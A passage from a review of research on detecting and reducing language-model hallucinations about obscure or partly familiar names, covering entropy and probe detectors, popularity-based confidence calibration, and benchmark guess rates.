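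To see how useful the checks would be in practice, Brzezinka ranked the names from safest to riskiest, calculated the error rate as each further name was let through, and averaged these rates. Semantic entropy had the lowest average across four models, at 0.71, against 0.80 for the probe. Most of that gap comes from Gemma-4-12B, where the grader usually marked refusals as correct. Across the other three models, semantic entropy averaged 0.82 and the probe 0.83, compared with 0.91 without a check.

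So neither check makes these models reliable about little-known Polish names. The averages also include invented names, which the probe screens out well, so they make it look better at preventing errors about partly familiar names than it is. Because the averages cover every possible cut-off, they don't measure how many right answers are lost at any particular one.

Brzezinka separated Gemma's refusals from its answers. Gemma answered for 149 real names, but its answers were usually correct for only 13 of them, and none of the checks distinguished those 13 from the rest much better than chance. Gemma's refusals therefore left many errors about real names, and adding a familiarity check to these refusals would not have removed them.

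It is also unclear whether the probe does better than looking up how popular a name is. Brzezinka reports that it does for Bielik, but gives average error rates of 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views, so either the figures are reversed or page views did better.

### Detecting invented details as the model writes

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every word-piece while a model writes a long answer. The probes target invented names, dates and citations in the answer, so they can be used even when the name in the question is familiar. To get training data, the team had models write detailed replies about subjects such as famous people and landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labelled it supported or unsupported.

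On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe separated supported details from unsupported ones with an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also made small adjustments to the model reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The better probe caught 72% of the unsupported details while wrongly flagging 10% of the supported ones. In a biography with 80 correct details and 20 invented ones, it would flag about 14 of the invented details and 8 of the correct ones.

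The labels limit how accurate such a probe can be. When the team planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them but also marked 16% of the unchanged details as false.

The team then used the probe to make Llama abstain on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. As soon as any word-piece scored above a threshold, the program stopped the answer and replaced it with "I don't know". Without the probe, Llama attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but Obeso and colleagues found that meaningfully reducing false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. They consider that loss too large for practical use.

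The questions in SimpleQA are about real subjects, and many of their names probably appeared in Llama's training data without the model learning the answers. This makes SimpleQA more relevant to partly familiar names than a test about invented countries. But the team did not sort the questions by how familiar the names were, so the probe may have mainly detected errors about obscure subjects.

The probes were also not designed to catch errors that wrongly connect real things, a weakness that matters particularly for partly familiar names. Obeso and colleagues point out that many errors are of this kind and contain no invented detail to find. For example, Claude credited Andrej Karpathy, a real researcher, with a real paper he did not write. The probes could still learn to catch some of these errors, because the team's labels sometimes covered whole phrases.

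The probes also worked on other models' answers, with an AUROC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on their own model's answers. In these cases the probe had no access to the internal state of the model that wrote the answer, so it must have relied on what its own model knew or on signs in the text. A detector that succeeds at spotting confabulation therefore may not have found the signal that made the model answer.

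### Adjusting confidence for popularity

Ni and colleagues tried to correct the confidence of six older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, on short questions about films, songs and basketball players. They trained a small network to estimate whether an answer was right, using the probability the model gave it and three measures of popularity: how famous the subject is, how famous the answer is, and how many Wikipedia articles mention both.

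With all three measures, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. The calibration error, which is the typical gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right, fell from 0.356 to 0.050. Most of this improvement didn't require any information about popularity, though:

| Confidence estimated from | Average confidence in wrong answers | Calibration error | Correctly sorted into right and wrong |
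|---|---|---|---|
| The model's probability, unadjusted | 0.765 | 0.356 | 77.1% |
| The probability, rescaled | 0.305 | 0.038 | 77.1% |
| The probability and the subject's fame | 0.322 | 0.054 | 77.9% |
| The probability and the answer's fame | 0.327 | 0.050 | 78.7% |
| The probability and shared articles | 0.265 | 0.051 | 82.6% |
| The probability and all three measures | 0.254 | 0.050 | 83.7% |

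Rescaling lowers the confidence of a model that is too sure of itself, but it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't make a wrong answer look riskier than a right one with the same probability. The last column shows whether a measure helps to tell wrong answers from right ones. Shared articles raised the figure in that column by more than five percentage points, while the subject's fame raised it by less than one.

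A film's fame is weak evidence that the model has named the right director. How often the film and the director appear together is much stronger evidence, which is a problem for any remedy that looks only at how familiar the name in the question is. However, the model's probability may already reflect part of the effect of fame, which would make fame look less useful than it is.

The remedy works less well for basketball players, where few articles mention both the player and a city. For these players, using all three measures raised the share of correctly sorted answers only from 68.7% to 71.8%. The gain also shrank when Ni and colleagues trained the network on one kind of question and used it on another. When the models estimated popularity themselves, without Wikipedia, the overall share rose only to 79.0%.

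The adjustment makes a model abstain only if a developer also sets a confidence threshold below which it must decline. With all three measures, about 16% of the answers would then be on the wrong side of that threshold, counting both wrong answers that the user would still see and right answers that the user would lose. The test covered real subjects from obscure to famous, so it must have included many partly familiar names. It had no invented names, which would have made the task easier.

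### How often current models guess

Developers can also train a model to decline more often, and the results vary widely between companies. On the AA-Omniscience test, the guess rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on this test, behind Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra's guess rate was 59% in November 2026 at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning. In the firm's October results, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

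If each of these models answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 24 wrong answers to the other 40, and Gemini 4 Argon fewer than two. The models seem unlikely to differ this much in how strongly they recognise names, since all have trained on huge amounts of text. Much of the difference must come from the rule that turns recognition into an answer, or from the model's ability to check whether it knows the fact itself.

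According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a guess rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose only modestly. More knowledge can't explain most of that fall, so OpenAI must have changed how readily the model answers.

A low guess rate doesn't require much knowledge. In one set of Artificial Analysis results, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can reach such a rate by declining almost every question it would get wrong, even if it also declines questions it could have answered. Neither the guess rate nor accuracy shows whether it declined questions it could have answered, because both count a declined question the same way whether or not the model knew the fact. Asking the model to guess on the questions it declined would measure how many correct answers it lost by declining.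 When OpenAI's researchers tried this with GPT-5-mini, the loss was small.

The questions in AA-Omniscience are about real subjects, so many of the errors probably involve partly familiar names. But the results don't divide the questions by familiarity, and a model with a guess rate of 4% could still make most of its few errors on such names. A model's overall figures could therefore improve while it remains weak on partly familiar names, just as Cheang and colleagues' refusal training left most of LLaMA's associated errors in place.

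Testers have started to reward caution as well. When the benchmark appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025), like Kalai and colleagues, argued against tests that don't penalise wrong answers. All but three of the models it tested then were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

Artificial Analysis now includes the 3,000-question test in its overall ranking of models, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Accuracy on the test makes up 10% of a model's overall score, and avoiding guesses makes up another 5%. The smaller weight still discourages guessing quite strongly. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, gets 20% wrong and declines 20%, one more guess raises its expected overall score only if that guess is more than about 77% likely to be right. A model that recognises a name but lacks the fact will seldom be that likely to guess correctly,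 so a developer who wanted a higher ranking would have a reason to train it to decline.
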